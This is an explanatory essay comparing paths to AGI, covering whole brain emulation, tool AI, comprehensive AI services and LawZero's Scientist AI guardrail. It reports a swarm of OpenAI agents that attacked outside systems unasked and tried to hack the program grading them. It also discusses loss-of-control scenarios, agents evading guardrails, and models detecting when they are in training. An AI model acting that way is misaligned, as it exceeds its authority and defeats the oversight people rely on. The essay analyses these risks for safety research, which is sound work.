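# Choosing among paths to AGI when their benefits and risks are only partly known

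## What the options are and what is at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, from writing software to designing a clinical trial. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. The possible paths to AGI differ in what kind of system is built, whether companies or governments build it, whether there is one project or a dozen, and whether it arrives soon or decades from now. They also differ in the benefits they would bring and the destruction they could cause. Much about these differences is unknown, and careful authors often cannot say whether switching from one path to another would help or harm.

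### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, notes that the word can also mean AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AI that can do all cognitive work can also do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help.

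Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It is a problem because developers train these systems rather than writing their goals directly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, hold that nobody can properly inspect the motives a system ends up with, or knows how to do so even in principle. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and favour an eventual worldwide halt to frontier development, so their view is a pessimistic one. It is unclear how much new science reliable alignment would take, and Amadori and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about superintelligence to this question. Even a perfectly aligned system could serve bad intentions, such as a dictator's.

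The meaning of AGI is much less settled. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes the common view as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. None of these definitions specifies whether the comparison is with an average human or the best human at each task. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses a stricter definition than most, requiring AI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level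 of expertise.

Forecasts of AGI depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions and cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey predates much of the recent progress, so the 69-year gap matters more than the dates. Part of the gap is real, since automating all labour takes deployment as well as ability, but some of it comes from how the question was put. The definition can also have financial consequences. Fletcher and Khan cite a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which may give a company a reason to delay declaring AGI.

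When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which people now conflate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, which learned by predicting text, were general but barely articulate. It would therefore be unwise to base a comparison of paths on the day someone declares AGI, especially because, as Sarma and colleagues stress, systems that meet no definition of AGI could still be dangerous in cyberattacks or biology.

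### One path, four choices

A development option is a way of reaching AGI or delaying it. It combines four choices: what kind of system to build, who builds it, how many projects there are, and when and how fast they go. Public debate tends to group these choices together. Barnett and Scher, for instance, discuss a "US National Project", in which the American government centralises the work under its control and races to build superintelligence before China. This plan settles who builds the system, how many projects there are and how fast they go, but someone who finds it alarming may object to only one of these. A government could run a single project slowly, and private companies can race as hard as any state.

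The proposal from Forethought, a research group, combines these choices differently. A coalition of democracies would sponsor the project but hire companies to build AGI. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, giving it a near-monopoly. The project's training runs would be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would bring AGI sooner. The resulting lead over competitors would let the project slow down during the dangerous period that follows.

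### The default path in late 2026

If nobody changes course, competing companies build ever more capable AI under limited regulation. Barnett and Scher called this default path "Light-Touch" in 2025, and the description still fits, though AI now does more of that work itself.

At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers there now supervise teams of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. At Anthropic the share passed 90% in September, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the company's estimate that its model Claude leads 26% of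 research and development as a whole, up from practically nothing at the start of the year, with more than 30,000 agents at work at any one time. Between 6 and 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research, go to safety monitoring. As of June, people still had a clear advantage in judging which problems are worth solving, according to company data described in HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

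Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks AI development is moving too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Other company heads called for a slower pace in the same weeks, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. Amodei wanted government regulation, while Huang and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the companies would pace themselves. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports.

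Anthropic has urged a slowdown, but it told investors in a filing that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development", as quoted by Business Standard. Race dynamics could explain both statements, since rival developers feel pressure to move faster and spend less on safety than each would choose alone. A simpler hypothesis is that investors and the public like to hear different things, and Anthropic speaks to each accordingly.

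The default path may not last. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it would stay stable. They expect governments to want more control once AI becomes important enough to militaries and economies.

### What AGI could bring

The reason to build AGI is that its benefits could be very large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. These are hopes, and he sells the technology, but he also has a personal reason to care about timing because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amadori and colleagues collect predictions that go further, up to a doubling of the human lifespan, as well as more modest ones that AI will matter about as much as electricity or microchips.

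AGI might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics or attacks on computer networks. One modest precedent is a defensive security project in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, according to HotHardware. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence will generally prevail over attack, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop.

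### Four dangers

Against these benefits, comparisons of paths mostly weigh four dangers, and Barnett and Scher use them as their criteria.

Loss of control is an outcome in which misaligned AI acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. It could happen suddenly, if a system cooperated until it was strong enough to seize power, or gradually, as people handed over one decision after another. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of how likely this is to end in human extinction, but the estimates vary too widely to treat as measurements. Of two pioneers of machine learning, Yann LeCun puts the probability at 0% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, puts it at more than 95%.

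Even without misalignment, people could use an obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. This risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access to powerful models, so theft and open release both increase it.

Great powers could go to war over superintelligence before anyone has built it. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first state with superintelligence could easily disarm all the others. A government that believes this doctrine has a motive to stop its rivals by extreme measures, even if the doctrine is false.

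Lasting authoritarian rule is the danger that remains even if alignment succeeds and no one starts a war. Whoever controls a superintelligence could use it to get around every existing political and military authority. Amadori and colleagues also describe a slower version, taken from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which is based on states that live off oil. In this version, rulers who can get their wealth from AI labour no longer need a productive population, so the population loses its leverage. Both are forms of power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control over others through its control of AI.

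Reducing one danger can increase another. In Barnett and Scher's ratings, moving from Light-Touch to a US National Project cuts the risk of misuse from high to low, but the risks of war and of a lasting bad order both rise from medium to high, and the risk of losing control stays high. They based these ratings on judgement rather than calculation. All four of their criteria are harms, and faster economic gains appear only in a separate list of advantages. None of the four covers serious economic disruption, which Amodei counts among the main risks. Unemployment and faked evidence may be more pressing for people who expect AI to replace workers without overturning the world order.

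### Three ways of not knowing

Forethought compares building AGI in a project run by the US government alone with building it in a project run by a coalition of democracies.

A coalition would limit what any single country could do with AGI. This should lower the risk of an AI-backed dictatorship, though nobody can say by how much.

It isn't known whether the project's lead over its competitors would grow or shrink, let alone by how much. Pooled resources could lengthen the lead, giving the project more time to pause if something goes wrong. But bureaucracy could slow the work until competitors overtake it. Forethought lists the longer lead as an advantage and the risk of falling behind as a disadvantage, and doesn't try to estimate the net effect.

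There are also relevant effects that nobody has thought of. Any example has to be hypothetical, because naming an effect means someone has thought of it. Forethought's design gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that can shut down the data centres, as a guard against an American takeover. If nobody had considered how much more easily a hostile intelligence service could corrupt any one of nine governments than a particular one, the comparison between this design and the alternatives would have looked complete but been wrong.

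If decision-makers know that an option's effect is good but not how large it is, they can choose the option without finding out, provided nothing else counts against it. They can't do this if they don't know whether the effect is good or bad. An effect they have overlooked is worse in one respect, because they don't know there is anything to be uncertain about.

### What would happen otherwise

Forethought writes that whether an international project is desirable "depends on what the realistic alternatives are". It finds that such a project has more legitimacy and a lower risk of dictatorship than one the United States runs alone. The international project has less legitimacy than one under the United Nations, but is more likely to happen. It is more centralised than private companies under regulation, so the worry about concentrated power counts against it in this comparison.

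A risky project may look intolerable compared with a world without AGI and still be the better choice if that world is not a realistic option. Anthropic reasons this way about itself, and HotHardware reports that the company thinks slowing down alone would mainly result in a different front-runner. If that is right, slowing down alone would add little safety, though a joint slowdown might add a lot. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and each has a commercial reason to believe it. Whether it is true depends on how close the rivals are and on whether one company's restraint would make it easier for governments to restrain the rest.

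Judging a path also requires a forecast of what would happen without it, and that forecast can be wrong. If Barnett and Scher are right that Light-Touch cannot last, then decades more of private competition is the wrong baseline for judging an international project. The real alternative might be a national project, and comparing the international project with that could change the verdict.

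## Copying the human brain or building AI by machine learning

The leading developers all build AI by machine learning, training large networks on data until they can do what the developers want. Another route, whole brain emulation, would copy one person's brain by scanning it in fine detail and running a software model that behaves much as that person would. Copies of enough people with different skills would together amount to AGI. People began comparing the two routes when nobody knew which would produce AGI first.

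### How emulation would work

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a technical roadmap for emulating a brain, following a workshop in Oxford. They divided the task into scanning, translation and simulation.

To scan a brain, technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it up and image the pieces under microscopes. This would destroy the brain. Workshop participants broadly agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.

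Translation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal each other. It also has to infer each cell's behavior from its appearance, which is harder. The output is a database of parts, with rules for how each part changes over time.

In the simulation, a computer applies those rules over and over. The model also needs a body and surroundings, either virtual or robotic, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days.

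A brain emulation has to behave like the original brain for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

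Much of emulation's appeal as an engineering project is that nobody would need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. In principle, a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules they follow would be enough. But this assumes that below some level of detail the brain's workings stop mattering individually, just as someone copying a program can ignore the physics of transistors. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no such level. The workshop's consensus put it somewhere in the wide range between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside cells. The roadmap would narrow that range by attempting emulations, first of a worm with 302 neurons, then of an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a human.

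### Why a copied brain might be safer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom saw three advantages in brain emulation. It would probably lead to a slower takeoff. It would also inherit human motives, whereas the developers of any other AI have to instil motives and hope they have succeeded. Finally, it might be easier to understand, since people have long experience of what humans can do and how they behave.

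The second attraction is hard to reconcile with the roadmap, whose central idea is that people can copy the brain without understanding it. An emulation would behave in familiar ways, but we would understand little of how it works. That may be good enough while it remains an ordinary person, but much less so once somebody starts improving it.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a 2011 talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon also argued that emulation could give safety researchers more time. She says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival with the atomic bomb. If a country had the same lead in emulation and could run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, it would have four thousand years of thinking time for safety work. That speed is doubtful. djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*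 (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a ceiling of about five times human speed on current hardware, because all the chips running an emulation must synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At that speed, a four-year lead would provide about twenty years of thinking time.

Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI* cites an informal poll at a 2009 Singularity Summit workshop, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. Summit attendees were self-selected, so the poll is evidence of little beyond what enthusiasts believed.

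A copied human brain would inherit bad motives as well as good ones. Salamon pointed out that a dictator could save a copy of someone in a convenient frame of mind and restart from it whenever the person's goals drifted. In *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) judged that the two most uncertain factors in the technology's future were whether the culture around it would be cooperative or competitive and whether tiny probes could gather data from living brains.

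An early emulation might not have the same motives as the person it was copied from. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane, but he did not assume they would be. djbinder points out that antidepressants, lost sleep and a change to one amino acid in an enzyme all measurably affect how people feel or think, so a copy with slightly wrong chemistry could be "effectively drunk or insane". The safety argument therefore applies to accurate emulations, and the first ones may not be accurate.

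### Brain-inspired AI and the second transition

An attempt to build emulations could first produce neuromorphic AI, which uses methods taken from the brain without copying any particular person's. For example, researchers who worked out how the brain's cortex learns could put the same method into an AI. Bostrom calls this technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to bring forward another. Neuromorphic AI would have no human motives, and its builders might not understand it, because they could imitate a mechanism without knowing why it works. Bostrom thought it was probably less safe than AI designed from scratch.

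*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) makes this objection more forcefully. Its author would welcome a true emulation, but thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, because AI developers would use whatever worked. A project is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish. Scientists might also use machine learning to fill in the parts of the brain they cannot measure. The result could resemble a person for thirty seconds and then stop resembling one as its inhuman learning methods took over. Filling gaps this way makes the system more capable but not much more human, so it would make emulation feasible sooner while weakening the reason to want it.

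If brain emulation succeeds, emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than biological researchers could, so Salamon calls emulation an unstable state. This route involves two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to other AI. The second should be safer than moving directly to other AI, because emulations could help manage it, but the first adds its own risk.

An illustration with invented numbers puts these considerations together. Say the direct route carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, so the chance of survival is 0.70. On the emulation route, brain-inspired AI arrives first with probability *n*, and then the risk is 50%. Otherwise emulation arrives as planned, and the two transitions carry risks of 10% and 15%. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Overall, the chance of survival on the emulation route is

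0.765(1 − *n*) + 0.5*n* = 0.765 − 0.265*n*.

This beats 0.70 only if *n* is below 0.065 / 0.265, or about 25%.

The threshold depends heavily on the other guesses. If the direct route carries a 40% risk and nothing else changes, emulation is the better choice up to an *n* of about 62%. If instead the second transition carries a 20% risk rather than 15%, the threshold falls to 9%. If that risk is above about 22%, emulation is the worse choice even if brain-inspired AI never arrives first. Nobody can estimate these risks well enough to tell 15% from 22%, so it is unclear whether promoting emulation would have helped or harmed. Bostrom, too, thought that putting emulation first should appeal mainly to people who were quite pessimistic about how humans would handle the direct route.

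### Can anyone choose the order?

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones to change the order in which they arrive. Bostrom's argument for it starts from the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible, as long as research continues. If so, refusing to develop a dangerous technology only postpones it. But the order can still matter a great deal, since a vaccine, for example, is more useful if it exists before an engineered virus gets out.

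One objection is that nobody can control which technology arrives first. Salamon was more uncertain about this than about any other part of her case. Emulation needs progress in hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience (modelling how neurons compute), and progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI. A donor who funds better imaging advances both technologies without knowing which gains more.

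Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks choosing the project carefully can influence the order. In his replies to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he distinguishes the cortex from regions that contain innate drives, such as those behind loneliness or compassion. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, which AI developers could exploit. They don't need to understand the drives to build AGI, so they won't necessarily work them out along the way, but anyone who wants an AI with decent motives might learn a lot from them. A map of the whole brain's wiring would help mainly with the drives, because they depend on thousands of distinctive small groups of neurons, and scientists carefully characterise about ten of these a year. The cortex is repetitive, so small studies have already found most of what a large map would show.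 In Byrnes's *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, the aim is to give AI something like the better human social instincts without copying any particular person.

The post's author doubts that anyone can make such distinctions reliably. People have often justified speeding up AI a little by promising a larger gain in safety, and both sides think the results have been bad. Funders couldn't tell the harmful projects from the useful ones. Byrnes answers that this record is a reason to be suspicious of such arguments, but not to stop evaluating them. He seems right, and he offers a usable test, which is whether AGI developers would need the finding anyway. The test doesn't justify pursuing emulation itself, though. Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities along the way.

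### Where emulation stands

The best results so far come from the fruit fly. In September 2026 an international team published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. According to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, seven electron microscopes ran for a year to produce the images, and AI assembled them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that people then spent 44 person-years checking the result. Two days after publication, a graduate student used GPT-6 Astra to connect a simulation of the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft.

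In March the startup Eon Systems announced a model of a fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, that controls a virtual body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video of the virtual fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon calls this a whole-brain emulation and wants to do the same for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company released the code for the brain model, which is based on a 2024 paper, but not for the connection to the body, which was the new part.

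These demonstrations are further from the goal than they look. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for nearly forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. According to djbinder, the most advanced model of the worm reproduces basic movement, but it cannot learn because its synapses never change, and it does not represent any particular worm. The biggest unknown is the set of rules by which synapses change over hours and days. Imaging a synapse in enough detail with a microscope destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same synapse change. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every impulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species.

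The same report estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, and djbinder estimates that scanning a whole brain would cost around $100 billion with today's electron microscopes. A newer method, which swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve it, might reduce the cost to $4 billion, but it would require combining techniques that currently work only separately.

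Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that his readers may well live to see a human brain running on a computer. If emulation first succeeds in a smaller brain, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. djbinder interprets the human emulation he describes as a generic brain that cannot learn.

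### What machine learning's lead has settled

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the original roadmap, asked in the title of a 2023 talk whether emulation was "Too Little, Too Late", according to the programme in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023). It is now almost certainly too late for emulation to arrive first. Some company heads already say that AGI is here, and djbinder, who thinks it is probably 5 to 10 years away, still sees almost no overlap with the dates for emulation. Sarma and colleagues point out that emulation has different bottlenecks, so it could keep advancing if machine learning stalled. That possibility is a reason to continue emulation research, but only a weak reason to expect emulation to arrive before AGI built by machine learning.

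Nobody made a determined effort to develop brain emulation before machine learning took the lead, so emulation's defeat tells us little about whether such an effort could have changed which came first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A new American brain-mapping project has $19 million for five years, according to WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026), while AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Machine learning won because it made products people would pay for, regardless of its safety.

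Trying to reverse the order now would achieve little. In the illustration, emulation's advantage was at most 6.5 percentage points, even assuming no risk of brain-inspired AI arriving first. If there is a 95% chance that machine learning arrives first whatever anyone funds, the expected gain shrinks to about a third of a percentage point.

The technology coupling objection has lost some force too, since AI now advances with little help from neuroscience. djbinder calculates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That figure is an expected value, and most such projects would fail. A project that discovered how the cortex learns could still bring AGI forward by far more, which is the case the objection was about.

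Machine learning has also changed the alternative to emulation. When Bostrom wrote, that alternative was AI designed from scratch, with no particular connection to people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and djbinder argues that they already contain a rich model of human values and that researchers can see more of their internal states than they could of an emulation's. Both claims may be true without being very reassuring, because a system can describe human values accurately without being motivated by them, and Barnett and Scher's objection that nobody can properly inspect an AI's motives still applies.

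Emulation might still arrive after AGI, with AI doing much of the research. Even then, brain tissue takes weeks to prepare and lab-grown neurons take months to mature, so djbinder expects the work to take at least six months and more realistically over a year. Each emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost around $40,000 an hour to run, while AI could do the same work for far less. So emulation would matter mainly if governments had halted other AI development for long enough to build it, and if copies of trusted people offered a safety benefit that wasn't available more cheaply. djbinder roughly estimates that there is about a 1% chance of both, and that $100 million spent today would bring emulation forward by around nine days.

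## Autonomous agents or systems that only advise

Machine learning can produce very different kinds of AGI. An agent pursues goals by taking actions such as booking a flight, running an experiment or changing code. Other systems only answer questions, make predictions or perform bounded tasks, and people decide what to do with the results. Supporters of advisory systems hope to get most of the benefits of AGI with much less risk of losing control. Sceptics reply that people will want agents anyway, and that an advisory system is easy to turn into an agent.

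### What makes a system an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so a model with internet access and a credit card has more of them than one that can only print a number. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a weather model trained only to fit past observations has no preference among the outcomes it predicts. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of loss of control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

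The boundary between autonomous agents and systems that only advise isn't sharp. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals in this sense, but a user can write a goal into the prompt and carry out whatever the model suggests. Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee human control either. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* points out that the less supervisors understand about what their AI helpers are doing, the less control they have.

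### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that suited humanity. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an agent would have a more than 90% chance of going badly, even if a hundred excellent experts had checked its design, because nobody could test the theory behind it before the world's fate depended on it.

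Karnofsky's model of a safer system was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. A tool then displays *A* to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries *A* out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can build a tool by leaving the execution out. The tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and researchers could use it to test proposed goals before building any agent.

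Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think, since finding a good answer among all possible answers requires a powerful search. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software searches without acting. Other critics said that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more.

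A harder problem is showing users what they need to know about a plan. A driver can see that a route crosses a closed bridge, but nobody can check a plan with ten thousand steps, so safety depends on what the summary leaves out. In a reader's joke preserved in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the tool prints "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later only crickets and sunshine are left. Such an omission doesn't require a motive to deceive, because the tool may simply not represent which side effects people care about.

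### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) whether AGI would be a single system. He observed that studies of superintelligence usually imagined one mind pursuing one goal, a picture that came from idealised models of human decision makers. He started instead from how people make and use AI. Developers do research to produce systems that perform tasks, and he called these systems services. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

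Generality comes from the ability to make new services. AI research is a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it piece by piece. One service might propose a design, another train it and a third test it. Eventually the services together could do essentially all cognitive work, though no single service could. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. People could still request an agent as one service among others, but EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes him as denying that agents are a "necessary engine of progress".

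Drexler meant this mostly as a description of where AI was heading, and it has partly held up. AI research is being automated task by task, by thousands of AI workers rather than one mind rewriting itself. But those workers are agents, and at Anthropic they are mostly copies of the same general model. The framework also gives no reason to expect a slow takeoff. According to Shah's (2019) summary, *Reframing Superintelligence* holds that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion before any single superintelligent agent exists.

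### Scientist AI

Karnofsky assumed builders could leave out the part of a program that acts. This is harder when developers train a system instead of writing it. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training gives a system goals that nobody intended. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers that people like teaches it to please them. They therefore propose an alternative, Scientist AI, that is trained differently.

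It has two components. The world model generates theories that could explain the available observations, written as statements about causes and effects. It doesn't settle on one theory but gives each a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(observations | theory)

Here *L* is the theory's length in bits, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable unless it explains the observations better. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make theories with hidden agendas less probable, because including an agent's plans would make a theory longer and probably worse at prediction.

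The inference machine is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. Ideally it averages the predictions of all the theories, according to their weights. As an invented example, suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but the chance of a fatal reaction to a new drug is 1% under one and 41% under the other. The average is 21%, but an ordinary network could learn only the more comforting theory and output 1%.

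Exact averaging would take far too much computing, so the network has to learn an approximation, partly from examples that the world model generates. Go shows why this might work. Playing it well takes a large network, but its rules fit on a page and can generate as many practice games as the network needs. The real world has no such short set of rules, and when the proposal appeared, researchers had used these methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

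Scientist AI also has to distinguish what people write from what is true. If a document says "AI will never surpass humans", the system records that somebody wrote that sentence. Possible reasons they wrote it include its truth and their own motives. A user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, rather than what a person would say about it.

Even an honest forecast can influence events, as when a published prediction sways an election. If several forecasts would each come true once published, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that users ask how likely an event would be if nobody saw the answer. They also propose giving the system no memory between questions, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

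The most practical use proposed for Scientist AI is as a guardrail on agents. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, it blocks the action. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could get around it. Guarding a superintelligent agent would therefore require a superintelligent predictor, which would be dangerous if someone turned it into an agent.

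### What LawZero has produced

LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the idea. In July 2026 it published a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The design now consists of a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that could help settle a question, much as a sketch of a proof makes a theorem easier to judge.

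Before training, software would rewrite nearly all text in the form "this person said X on this date". It would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs, the results of computations and hypotheses still to be judged. Training would never use the real-world effects of the Predictor's answers. Developers couldn't choose between two saved versions by checking whose forecasts were more accurate after release, because that could favour a version that made its own forecasts come true.

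The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training objective equally well. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

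The comparison must be between Predictors that fit equally well. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks would be little comfort, because good predictors of any kind are also extremely rare there and training still finds them. The paper argues that *R* is small because a catastrophe would take many coordinated underestimates of harm, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement. The algorithm for rewriting the text is so far only a list of requirements, and the assumption that the system will learn to judge truth in fields with few direct measurements is untested.

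The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. It also doesn't guarantee that the training data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the work makes a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

LawZero has also run experiments on existing language models, in which Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and colleagues disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. According to LawZero, all the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one that developers have used in training and another that developers sometimes add when a model is in use. A model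 might therefore be able to detect that it is in training. That would be a reason to distrust safety methods that rely on how a model behaves in training, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI would work.

### Why people may choose agents anyway

The best-known reply to tool AI is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern. His economic argument is that people mostly want things done for them, and would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions. Requiring human approval also limits speed. If people account for half the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. Human approval can also stop being useful. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the computer's play, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

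Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn more from the same resources. An agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool at anything. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that engineers can't keep a system docile just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness tends to make it more driven.

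The argument about intelligence is weaker than it looks. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and a system can make these without any power over the outside world. Experiments do require action, but under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the AI would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, and people would carry them out. This would be slower, but people would learn the same things. The claim that an agent can match any tool by choosing not to act is about performance, and it assumes the agent has learned when not to act.

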